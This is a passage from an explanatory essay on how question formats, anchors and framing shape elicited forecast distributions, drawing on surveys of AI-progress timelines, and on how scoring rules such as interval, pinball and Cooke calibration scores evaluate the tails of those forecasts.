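The interface also affects forecasters' answers. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared two ways of filling bins in ten studies with 14,553 participants. With the Distribution Builder, people place markers in the bins, much as Goldstein and Rothschild's participants did. With sliders, which are common in online surveys, they set a percentage for each bin. The Distribution Builder was more accurate, though results were mixed when the true distribution had a long right tail. People using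 sliders tended to start with the lowest bins and put too much probability there. If the bins are dates, this would make a technology look closer than the forecaster believes. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* introduces a click-and-drag tool that avoids separate bins and produced less bias than sliders, a text-based form or an interface like one on a popular forecasting website.

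### Which format identifies good forecasters?

An organisation that runs many forecasting questions also wants to know whose answers to trust next time. Bins were much worse than quantiles for identifying these people in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,147 people online and gave them sets of six forecasting questions over several surveys. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, participants gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. In the bin format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from less than 80 roubles to 95 or more.

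Zhu and colleagues then checked whether people who did well in one survey also did well in others. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins. For quantiles, accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth, compared with 17% for bins. Quantile scores were also more consistent within each set of six questions.

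Simulations pointed to a reason. If the outcome lands about where people expected, most forecasters have put plenty of probability on the right bin and their scores bunch together, so the score can't separate the good from the very good. If the outcome is extreme, a perfect score goes to a poor forecaster who happened to put everything on the end bin. Bins also discard information. A forecaster who expected 96 roubles and one who expected 300 would both have put most of their probability on "95 or more". (The scores come from different formulas in the two formats, so part of the gap could lie in the scoring.)

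The quantile format also produced more mistakes. Some participants gave their five values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, perhaps because they were drawing a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles for finding talented forecasters, but also want clearer instructions and better screens.

A format can give reliable scores and still produce bad tails. Suppose every participant gave 90% intervals half as wide as they should be. Those who knew more would still score better in survey after survey, so the scores would be highly reliable. Yet about one outcome in five would exceed the 95% quantile, when only one in twenty should. Zhu and colleagues' correlations show that quantile answers rank people consistently, which is useful for choosing a panel, but not whether the panel's 95% quantiles are high enough.

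### Asking for both and averaging

A questioner can use both formats and average the answers, which should cancel some of the errors if each format introduces its own. Using both also shows how far apart the answers are. The gap can be large, as in surveys that asked AI researchers about fixed years and fixed probabilities.

An analyst can combine a forecaster's quantile and bin answers by averaging the quantiles, or by averaging the probabilities of exceeding each value and reading the quantiles off the combined curve. Suppose the quantile answers fit a lognormal with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, while the bin answers fit one with the same median and a log standard deviation of 1. The 95% quantiles are 23 and 52 years, and the 99% quantiles are 32 and 102 years. Both methods give 37 years at 95%, but at 99% averaging the quantiles gives 67 years and averaging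 the probabilities gives 78.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give distributions with the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower one. This can help when the individual forecasts are too wide, but it is a drawback for fat-tailed quantities, since people's extreme quantiles are usually too close to the centre already. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* covers 49 studies of combining different experts' forecasts, and in 28 of them a standard statistical test would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate.

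With either kind of average, the upper quantile can't exceed the higher of the two answers. If the technology's true 95% quantile were 78 years, the forecaster who gave 23 and 52 would do better to keep 52 than to average the two.

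## Anchors and framing effects

When a forecaster gives 23 years in one format and 52 in another, some of the gap is probably systematic, because each format shows the forecaster different numbers and words. Averaging the two answers treats the whole gap as random error. An anchor is a number that is present when someone answers a question and pulls their answer towards it. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its logical meaning.

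The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% from people who saw 10 and 45% from people who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial number, adjust it until the answer seems plausible, and stop too soon.

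Tversky and Kahneman applied the same reasoning to estimates of quantities. One group gave the 10% or 90% quantile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. Another group saw the typical answers and gave the odds against the true value lying beyond them. If the two formats were interchangeable, the odds would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events it had marked as 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second was slightly too cautious, since events it rated 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the first group had moved outwards from a best guess, while the second had started from even odds or from the value in the question.

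A gap of this size matters a great deal in a fat tail. The forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, has a 90% quantile of 36 years, so they should give odds of 9 to 1 that the technology will arrive within 36 years. If they say 3 to 1 when asked, an analyst who fits a lognormal curve through that answer and the median gets a 99% quantile of about 830 years instead of 102.

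### Anchors from the forecaster and from the question

Forecasters can set their own anchor, for example by writing down a best guess before giving bounds. The experiments on question order suggest that this does little harm.

People seem to find it harder to resist anchors they are given than anchors they think of themselves. Epley and Gilovich found in 2005 that warnings and payments for accuracy made people move further from their own starting points, but not from numbers an experimenter gave them. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson found in 2010 that payments could also help with supplied numbers if people knew which way to adjust. Forecasters of fat-tailed quantities often don't know which way to adjust, so leaving unnecessary numbers out of the question is safer than warning people about them.

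Forecasters need to know the current level of a quantity, so it is hard to leave out of a question, but the figure they are given can be wrong. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median expert forecast of 18%, which they describe as a fourfold rise from 4.1% in late 2024. But the panellists had seen a baseline of 2%, from an earlier version of the source, so they were forecasting a ninefold rise. With the correct baseline, their forecast would have been 37% if they were applying a multiple, but still 18% if they were reasoning directly about the share in 2030. Measuring how far the wrong baseline pulled the forecasts would require a second group that saw the correct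 one.

Bin edges also carry information. Someone who knew nothing about the currency could infer from the five bins in Zhu and colleagues' rouble question that the organisers expected a rate somewhere near 80 to 95, while people who answered in quantiles saw no exchange rates. Fox and Clemen found in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories lean towards equal shares. A participant who started from equal shares would put a fifth of the probability on 95 or more, but would have put a third there if the organisers had split that bin in two at 120.

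The ends and midpoint of a probability scale can have a similar effect. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to collect probabilities from cancer specialists, who marked several answers on one line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists felt the line gave them too little to go by, and the researchers suspected them of spacing their marks to look neat. Neat spacing is a serious problem for rare events, because 1-in-1,000 and 1-in-100 chances both belong very close to 0.

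### One survey, several dates

The largest demonstration of these effects in forecasting comes from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Half of them gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probability format). The other half gave the probability that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and usually 50 years (the fixed-value format). Each person kept the same format throughout.

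The survey also asked about full automation in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

| Question | Format | Date with a 50% chance |
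|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Fixed probabilities | 17 years ahead (about 2040) |
| All tasks | Fixed years | 34 years ahead (about 2057) |
| All tasks | Both combined | 2047 |
| All occupations | Both combined | 2116 |

The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. The 69-year gap between the two medians is puzzling, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Earlier rounds of the survey, in 2016 and 2022, also produced gaps of more than 60 years, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

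Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations, and it may not be purely a framing effect. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work, or of actual adoption, only when they read the word "occupation".

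Respondents got the same definition whichever format they saw, which makes the gap between formats easier to interpret. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answer to each question before any curve-fitting. Among people asked for years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of full task automation, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Joining those points with straight lines allows a rough comparison with the people asked for probabilities.

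| Years ahead | Chance stated directly | Chance implied by the stated years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

Anchoring on even odds can't explain this pattern alone. It would pull the 23% at 10 years upwards and leave the 50% at 20 years unchanged, but the stated chances were lower in both cases. Perhaps mentioning 40 years in the question makes 10 and 20 years seem early, whereas people who supply the dates start from their own best guess. People may also hesitate to type a high probability for something as dramatic as full automation. The gap also appears for milder milestones, such as automating retail sales. About 85% of those asked for the date with a 50% chance of this happening gave 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those asked for the chance by 2043 gave 50% or more.

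Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. This is reasonable when nothing favours either one, but a reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that it is a compromise between two groups whose medians differed by a factor of two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a later survey that also split its respondents between the two formats, and it would be good if more surveys did.

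### How curve-fitting and averaging shape the tail

To combine the formats, Grace and colleagues fitted a complete distribution to each person's three answers. They used a gamma distribution, which covers positive quantities and has a late tail that thins out much faster than a lognormal's. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

The choice of fitted curve matters most when the answers stop well short of the tail. Among respondents who gave probabilities for the automation of all occupations, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A respondent who gave those answers would have left 90% of the probability beyond 50 years. A gamma curve through the answers for 20 and 50 years has a median of about 160 years and a 90% quantile of about 370, while a lognormal through the same points has a median of about 230 years and a 90% quantile of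 about 1,050. Both curves give less than 1% at 10 years, so the respondent's answers don't favour either one.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. The fitting method counted an error of five percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve, although moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of a later date from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski found that, when the gamma fitted poorly, it tended to match two of the answers and miss the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

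Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Most of the spread in the combined forecast comes from disagreement between respondents, so errors in individual curves have little effect on it. But an analyst who wants to know what one expert thinks about the tail should go back to that expert's answers.

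The method of averaging had a much larger effect. Suppose five experts give chances of 10%, 30%, 95%, 99% and 100% that a technology will have arrived by some late year. The mean is 67% and the median is 95%. For an early year, they might give 0%, 0%, 1%, 10% and 60%, with a mean of 14% and a median of 1%. Taking medians gives a narrower forecast because it ignores how far the minority is from everyone else. Adamczewski used the median partly because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines years or probabilities, but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations.

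| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, compared with the published 2116. The pooled forecast has an earlier 80% date than either of the forecasts it replaces. Averaging the probabilities from the two questions would have put that date between 2110 and 2843, so using medians must have shortened the tail. For a date with a long late tail, the mean of probabilities is safer because it keeps some weight on the people who expect a very long wait.

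Averaging the years themselves would not help, because a few people evidently typed enormous numbers. The mean number of years given until a 10% chance of automating all occupations was about 508,000, while the median was 40.

Readers then choose among the results. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Of the seven that reported a date for full automation, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both dates. He recommends publishing a single pooled forecast with two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, since most readers will remember only one result. A pooled range is harder to cherry-pick, but it hides the 69-year gap, which is a good reason to doubt that the respondents had settled views.

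### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most extreme framing result concerns very small probabilities. In a survey connected with its tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% overall and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the subject experts in the tournament.

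The institute then went back to people from the same sample, showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than before.

This experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Someone answering in whole percentages can't go below 1% without answering zero, and people seldom use percentages for events as rare as a lightning death. But the lightning example is itself an anchor. Testing the two changes separately would take two more groups: one that sees the rare examples and answers in percentages, and one that sees only common events, such as a die landing on five, and answers in odds.

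The institute did part of this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said it had tried removing the rarest examples from the list. Several people then gave the lowest probability that remained. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers are closer to a verbal description than to an estimate. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at about 15%.

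Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably more common and said 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. The case for them is weaker for extinction, which has no comparable record.

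According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers who compare a 1-in-500 chance with a 1-in-700 chance may think the second is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number. A forecaster filling in the X in "1 in X" could make the same mistake. A fixed denominator, as in "5 in every 100", avoids it, but the questioner has to choose that denominator, and it would have to be very large for events this rare.

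It is also unclear how far the result applies to experienced forecasters. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants than for the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Another reader agreed that the effect was probably smaller but noted that it could still be very large. A thousandfold drop would be much smaller than the public's, yet it would lower the superforecasters' median from 1% to 1 in 100,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not run the test on experts or superforecasters.

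### When a vote share became a probability

A framing problem can also arise after forecasters have answered. The survey behind the first LEAP report described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The report, in November 2025, presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

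Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, may imply that the candidate's chance of winning is much higher than 55%.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their forecast for the vote share has a mean of 26% and a median of 10%. Whether they should report the mean or the median depends on how the organisers score errors, as with any single best guess. A panellist who misreads the question will answer 20%. One panellist admitted in the discussion that they had misunderstood it, and others probably had too.

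The organisers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That lets the organisers score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. The mistake was to present the result as the answer to a simpler question. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

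Bouchard's other main criticism was of the scenarios. In the slowest one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists could not choose a scenario with less progress than that. A panellist who saw this as the floor might have shifted every answer upwards.

One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower, that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that other survey questions let people forecast very little progress. Another participant argued that panellists would have favoured the slow scenario much more heavily if they had thought it required a lot of progress. Bouchard replied that the answers to a single version cannot rule out a framing effect. Bouchard is right, though the answers to the other questions limit how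 large the effect could plausibly be.

Some of the same researchers later asked for the probabilities directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61.4% chance, which leaves 38.6% for the slow scenario. LEAP experts had expected the slow scenario to get only 28% of votes, but the respondents and dates were different, so the wording may not explain the gap.

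In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked a clearer question about panel opinion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the expected year if this happens. The median expert said 80% and 2050. Because the 2050 figure assumes that the event happens, it is not the date by which experts think the event as likely as not, though a reader could easily take it for that. Allowing for the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen, and using the experts' 75% quantile of 2065, puts that date at about 2057.

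### What a surprise question would change

A plain surprise question ("How late would this have to arrive to surprise you?") mentions no probability, so it avoids the choice between percentages and odds. It also contains no dates or bins, so it can't suggest a time scale as the fixed-year questions may have done. An analyst loses the first advantage by then asking for the chance of passing the bound, and the doctors' version of the question loses the second by naming a time frame of 12 months.

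A surprise question might also have made the LEAP mistake less likely. The panellist in the example expects either about 10% or about 90% of the votes to go to "rapid", and might say that only a share below 5% or above 95% would be surprising. Nobody would report that range as a single probability, but it also wouldn't show that the panellist thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

Other effects would remain. Forecasters would still see the wrong baseline for work hours and the same three scenarios. Someone who gives a later date for "all occupations" than for "all tasks" would presumably also give later surprise bounds for occupations, since the definition comes before the question in either case. Forecasters can also start from their own best guess and move too little from it when looking for a surprising value. An analyst who combines many people's bounds still has to choose a curve for the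 tail and a way of averaging.

It is still unclear whether a supplied number moves surprise bounds less than it moves quantiles. Alpert and Raiffa varied their wording for an extreme value, but they didn't compare students who were given a number with students who weren't. A direct test would tell half of a group of forecasters about a technology that took 15 years and the other half about one that took 60, then ask some people in each half for a surprise bound and others for a 95% quantile. If the longer example raised the quantiles by half and the surprise bounds by only a tenth, that would be a good reason to prefer surprise questions when a baseline is unavoidable. The test would need to include experienced forecasters, since most of the evidence on supplied anchors comes from students and the public.

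## Scoring the tails and the number of questions it takes

Experiments on wording can show that two questions produce different tails, but only comparing the forecasts with outcomes can show which tails are right. The simplest comparison is the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Forecasters can easily game it by mixing infinitely wide intervals with a few that are certain to miss.

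Honest forecasters can also get good hit rates by accident. Someone whose 90% intervals are much too wide on familiar questions and much too narrow on unfamiliar ones may still have a 90% hit rate overall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a forecaster who mixes the correct forecast in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down at random. Every forecast is biased, but the biases cancel out, and central intervals at every level contain the right share of outcomes.

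### Scores for quantiles and intervals

A better check also measures how far the outcome lay from the forecast. The pinball score does this for a single quantile. For the quantile with probability τ, the penalty is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the stated value and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. For a 95% quantile of a date, the penalty is 0.95 for each year the event happens after the stated date and 0.05 for each year it happens before.

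Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantile they believe. Suppose the forecaster in the running example, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1, is considering 40 years as the 95% quantile. They think the technology is 92% likely to arrive before then and 8% likely to arrive later. Moving to 41 would add 0.05 to the penalty if it arrives earlier and subtract 0.95 if it arrives later, so the move lowers the expected penalty. Raising the answer further keeps lowering it until the chance of a later arrival has fallen to 5%.

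Scores designed for probabilities don't work for quantiles, as Jose and Winkler showed in *Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009). The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Suppose a forecaster has to name a date with a 95% chance of arrival before it, and expects a Brier score on that 95%. They should name a date a million years away, because the penalty is then almost certain to be 0.05² (0.0025), whereas the penalty for an arrival after the named date would be 0.95² (about 0.9).

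The interval score adds the pinball scores for the two ends of a central interval and rescales the total. For an interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, it comes to

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

Lower scores are better, although some papers reverse the sign. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each year by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 20 years of extra width. The table gives the scores for two 90% intervals for the technology in the running example.

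| 90% interval | Outcome: 12 years | Outcome: 60 years | Average, if the forecaster's belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 52 years | 50.1 | about 210 | 84 |
| 5 to 20 years | 15 | 815 | 131 |

The narrow interval scores better for about 65% of technologies, but it scores so much worse on the rest that the wide interval does better on average. Over ten independent technologies, the overprecise forecaster would still have the better total score about one time in five.

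Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, trace this score to Winkler (1972). They prove that it is essentially the only suitable score for central intervals if misses on either side must count equally and adding a constant to every number must leave the score unchanged. Those conditions make sense for temperatures but are less natural for waiting times, where errors are multiplicative.

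For quantities like these, the scorer can first take logarithms of the interval and the outcome. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, because the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile. With an outcome of 60 years, the two intervals then score 6.2 and 23. Log scores also don't depend on units, so a scorer can average them across questions about years, dollars and deaths without the largest numbers dominating the average. Taking logarithms is almost essential for the heaviest tails. If a quantity has no finite mean, as Taleb and colleagues report for pandemic deaths, the expected interval score in raw units is infinite whatever interval the forecaster gives, so forecasters have no incentive to give an honest one.

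Epidemiologists use a version called the weighted interval score, which covers the whole forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, with probabilities from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score multiplies each interval score by α/2 and averages the results together with the error of the median, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in the field.

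### Why surprise bounds have no score

Surprise bounds come without an α, so we can't calculate an interval score for them. If a forecaster gives surprise bounds of 5 and 20 years and the technology takes 60, the score is 175 if the bounds are a 50% interval, 815 if they are a 90% interval and 4,015 if they are a 98% interval.

The forecaster could supply the missing probability, but the score would then influence the choice. Under the belief in the running example, the expected score is 84 for an honest 90% interval and 38 for an honest 50% interval, so a forecaster who wants a good score should claim little confidence. Roger Cooke makes the same complaint in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022). The weighted score multiplies by α/2, which reverses the problem. The expected scores become 4.2 and 9.6, and the best strategy is to give an enormous interval and claim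 near certainty. The questioner therefore has to fix the probability in advance, which turns the surprise question into a quantile question.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that no scoring rule makes honesty uniquely best when forecasters are asked for any range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. For many kinds of distribution, the same is true of the shortest such range. The question can be scored if it specifies where the ends belong, for example at the 5% and 95% quantiles. Forecasters can instead be asked which ten-year window is most likely to contain the arrival and scored only on whether it does, but the answer doesn't show how wide the forecast is.

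If a surprise question states a probability, forecasters have to deal with percentages, which the format otherwise avoids, and their answers may be little more precise, since Alpert and Raiffa's students gave much the same extremes whatever probability they were told. One compromise is to collect everyone's surprise bounds first, then ask every forecaster for the chance that the true value passes each bound, and score those answers with the Brier score. Forecasters have to judge other people's bounds as well as their own, because otherwise someone could name a bound of a million years, give it a 0% chance of being passed and get a perfect score.

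An analyst who only wants to recalibrate a forecaster's bounds from past misses doesn't need a score. A rough penalty might be good enough for practice, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues that training tools may sometimes do better with an intuitive score than with one that strictly rewards honesty. But neither approach is a fair way to judge a contest between forecasters.

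### How many questions it takes

Ordinary overprecision usually shows up within about ten questions. A forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated has a 1.3% chance of missing on four or more of ten questions. One whose "90%" intervals contain the outcome half the time, as in the laboratory studies, has an 83% chance of doing so.

Errors further out in the tails take many more questions to detect. The table shows how four forecasters who all claim to give 98% intervals would do on 50 independent questions. The last row uses the hit rate of the students whom Alpert and Raiffa asked for 1% and 99% quantiles.

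| True coverage | Expected misses | Chance of no misses | Chance of four or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 36% | 2% |
| 96% | 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 75% |
| 54% | 23 | almost none | almost certain |

The forecaster with 96% coverage misses twice as often as they should, yet they are about as likely to have a perfect record as to have the four misses that would flag them. A scorer would need more than 400 questions to have an 80% chance of catching this forecaster while wrongly accusing a good one no more than 5% of the time. A perfect record over 50 questions is also weak evidence of good calibration, because anyone with a true miss rate below about 6% could plausibly achieve it.

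Each further step into the tail multiplies the number of questions needed to score a quantile. A 99.9% quantile should produce one miss in 1,000 questions, and a scorer would need several thousand questions to tell an accurate quantile from one that misses twice as often. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on scoring statistical models, notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

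### Correlated questions

These figures assume that misses are independent, which is rarely true of AI benchmark forecasts. If a forecaster gives upper quantiles for ten benchmarks' year-end scores and a company releases an unexpectedly strong model in November, several scores may exceed their upper quantiles together.

If the misses on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula counts the n questions as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent questions, so five years of such surveys, with 50 questions in all, count as about nine. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the 50 questions count as only about 18.

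In the extreme case, all ten benchmarks hit or miss together each year, so the scorer effectively has only five independent questions. A forecaster whose "98%" intervals have only 90% coverage then has a 59% chance of a perfect record, compared with 0.5% if all the questions were independent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of at least one year with ten misses, which would look like strong evidence of overconfidence to anyone who treated the questions as independent.

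Bracher and colleagues describe the same problem in epidemics, where one wave affects many regions. They say the usual test for comparing two forecasting methods has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other. They also recommend looking at short and long horizons separately, because scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate the average. Someone scoring AI forecasts could at least report results year by year and add questions whose answers depend on other causes, such as chip exports or electricity prices.

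### Cooke's calibration score

Cooke's classical model is designed for panels of experts who can answer only a few test questions. Each expert gives 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for about ten quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The five quantiles divide the possible values into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true values.

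The analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p by calculating 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions. If the expert's quantiles are right and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large under those conditions. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows two invented experts with ten questions each.

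| | Below 5% quantile | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Expert B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.06 |

The analyst then multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher when the expert's quantiles are close together, and uses the product as the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by being precise. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01, get no weight.

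Expert B's 90% intervals missed half the true values. A calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 600 tries, yet B just passes a cut-off of 0.05, because ten answers spread over six ranges are too few for a more precise judgement. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions identify only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that saves the experts' time, since differences within panels are usually large.

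Evidence from real panels supports him on that point. Cooke reports 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 test questions. In 45 of the studies, the weighted combination was better calibrated than a simple average of the experts. That comparison favours the weighted version because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, but an analysis that used separate questions for the two steps also found a clear difference. Cooke and his colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much the experts would differ by luck alone. The real panels' average calibration beat about 76% of their shuffled versions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

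Cooke prefers to judge a set of answers together because scores for single questions can miss a pattern. If someone gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses, a question-by-question score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. This is a good reason to report a calibration check alongside the interval score. But Cooke's score treats an outcome just past the 95% quantile the same as one ten times further out. He also chose an information measure that is insensitive to the tails because, he argues, experts' judgements constrain the tails poorly, so the method is better for choosing experts than for checking their forecasts of extremes.

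### The forecaster's dilemma

When people judge tail forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were finally acquitted in 2015.

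They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. The perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, which explained a third of the variance. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. A third forecaster always gave the long-run average. The table shows their average errors, in standard deviations.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
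|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when they restricted proper scores for full probability forecasts to extreme outcomes.

In the running example, suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 52 years as the 95% quantile for every technology. If the scorer looks only at technologies that took more than 52 years, the forecaster will have missed every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point that sorting forecasts by their outcomes is enough to bias the evaluation. Sorting by the forecast avoids this bias, so a scorer can take all the technologies to which the forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of taking 50 years or more and count how many did.

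Another remedy is to keep every case and score only part of each forecast. The scorer takes each threshold above a chosen high value, applies the Brier score to the forecaster's probability of staying below it, and adds up the results. The extremist is then penalized for every false alarm. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist scored 0.575. However, Lerch and colleagues found that concentrating on the tail didn't make it easier to tell a correct bell curve from a fatter-tailed alternative. For the most extreme thresholds, scoring the whole forecast revealed the difference far more often.

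### Checking the tail itself

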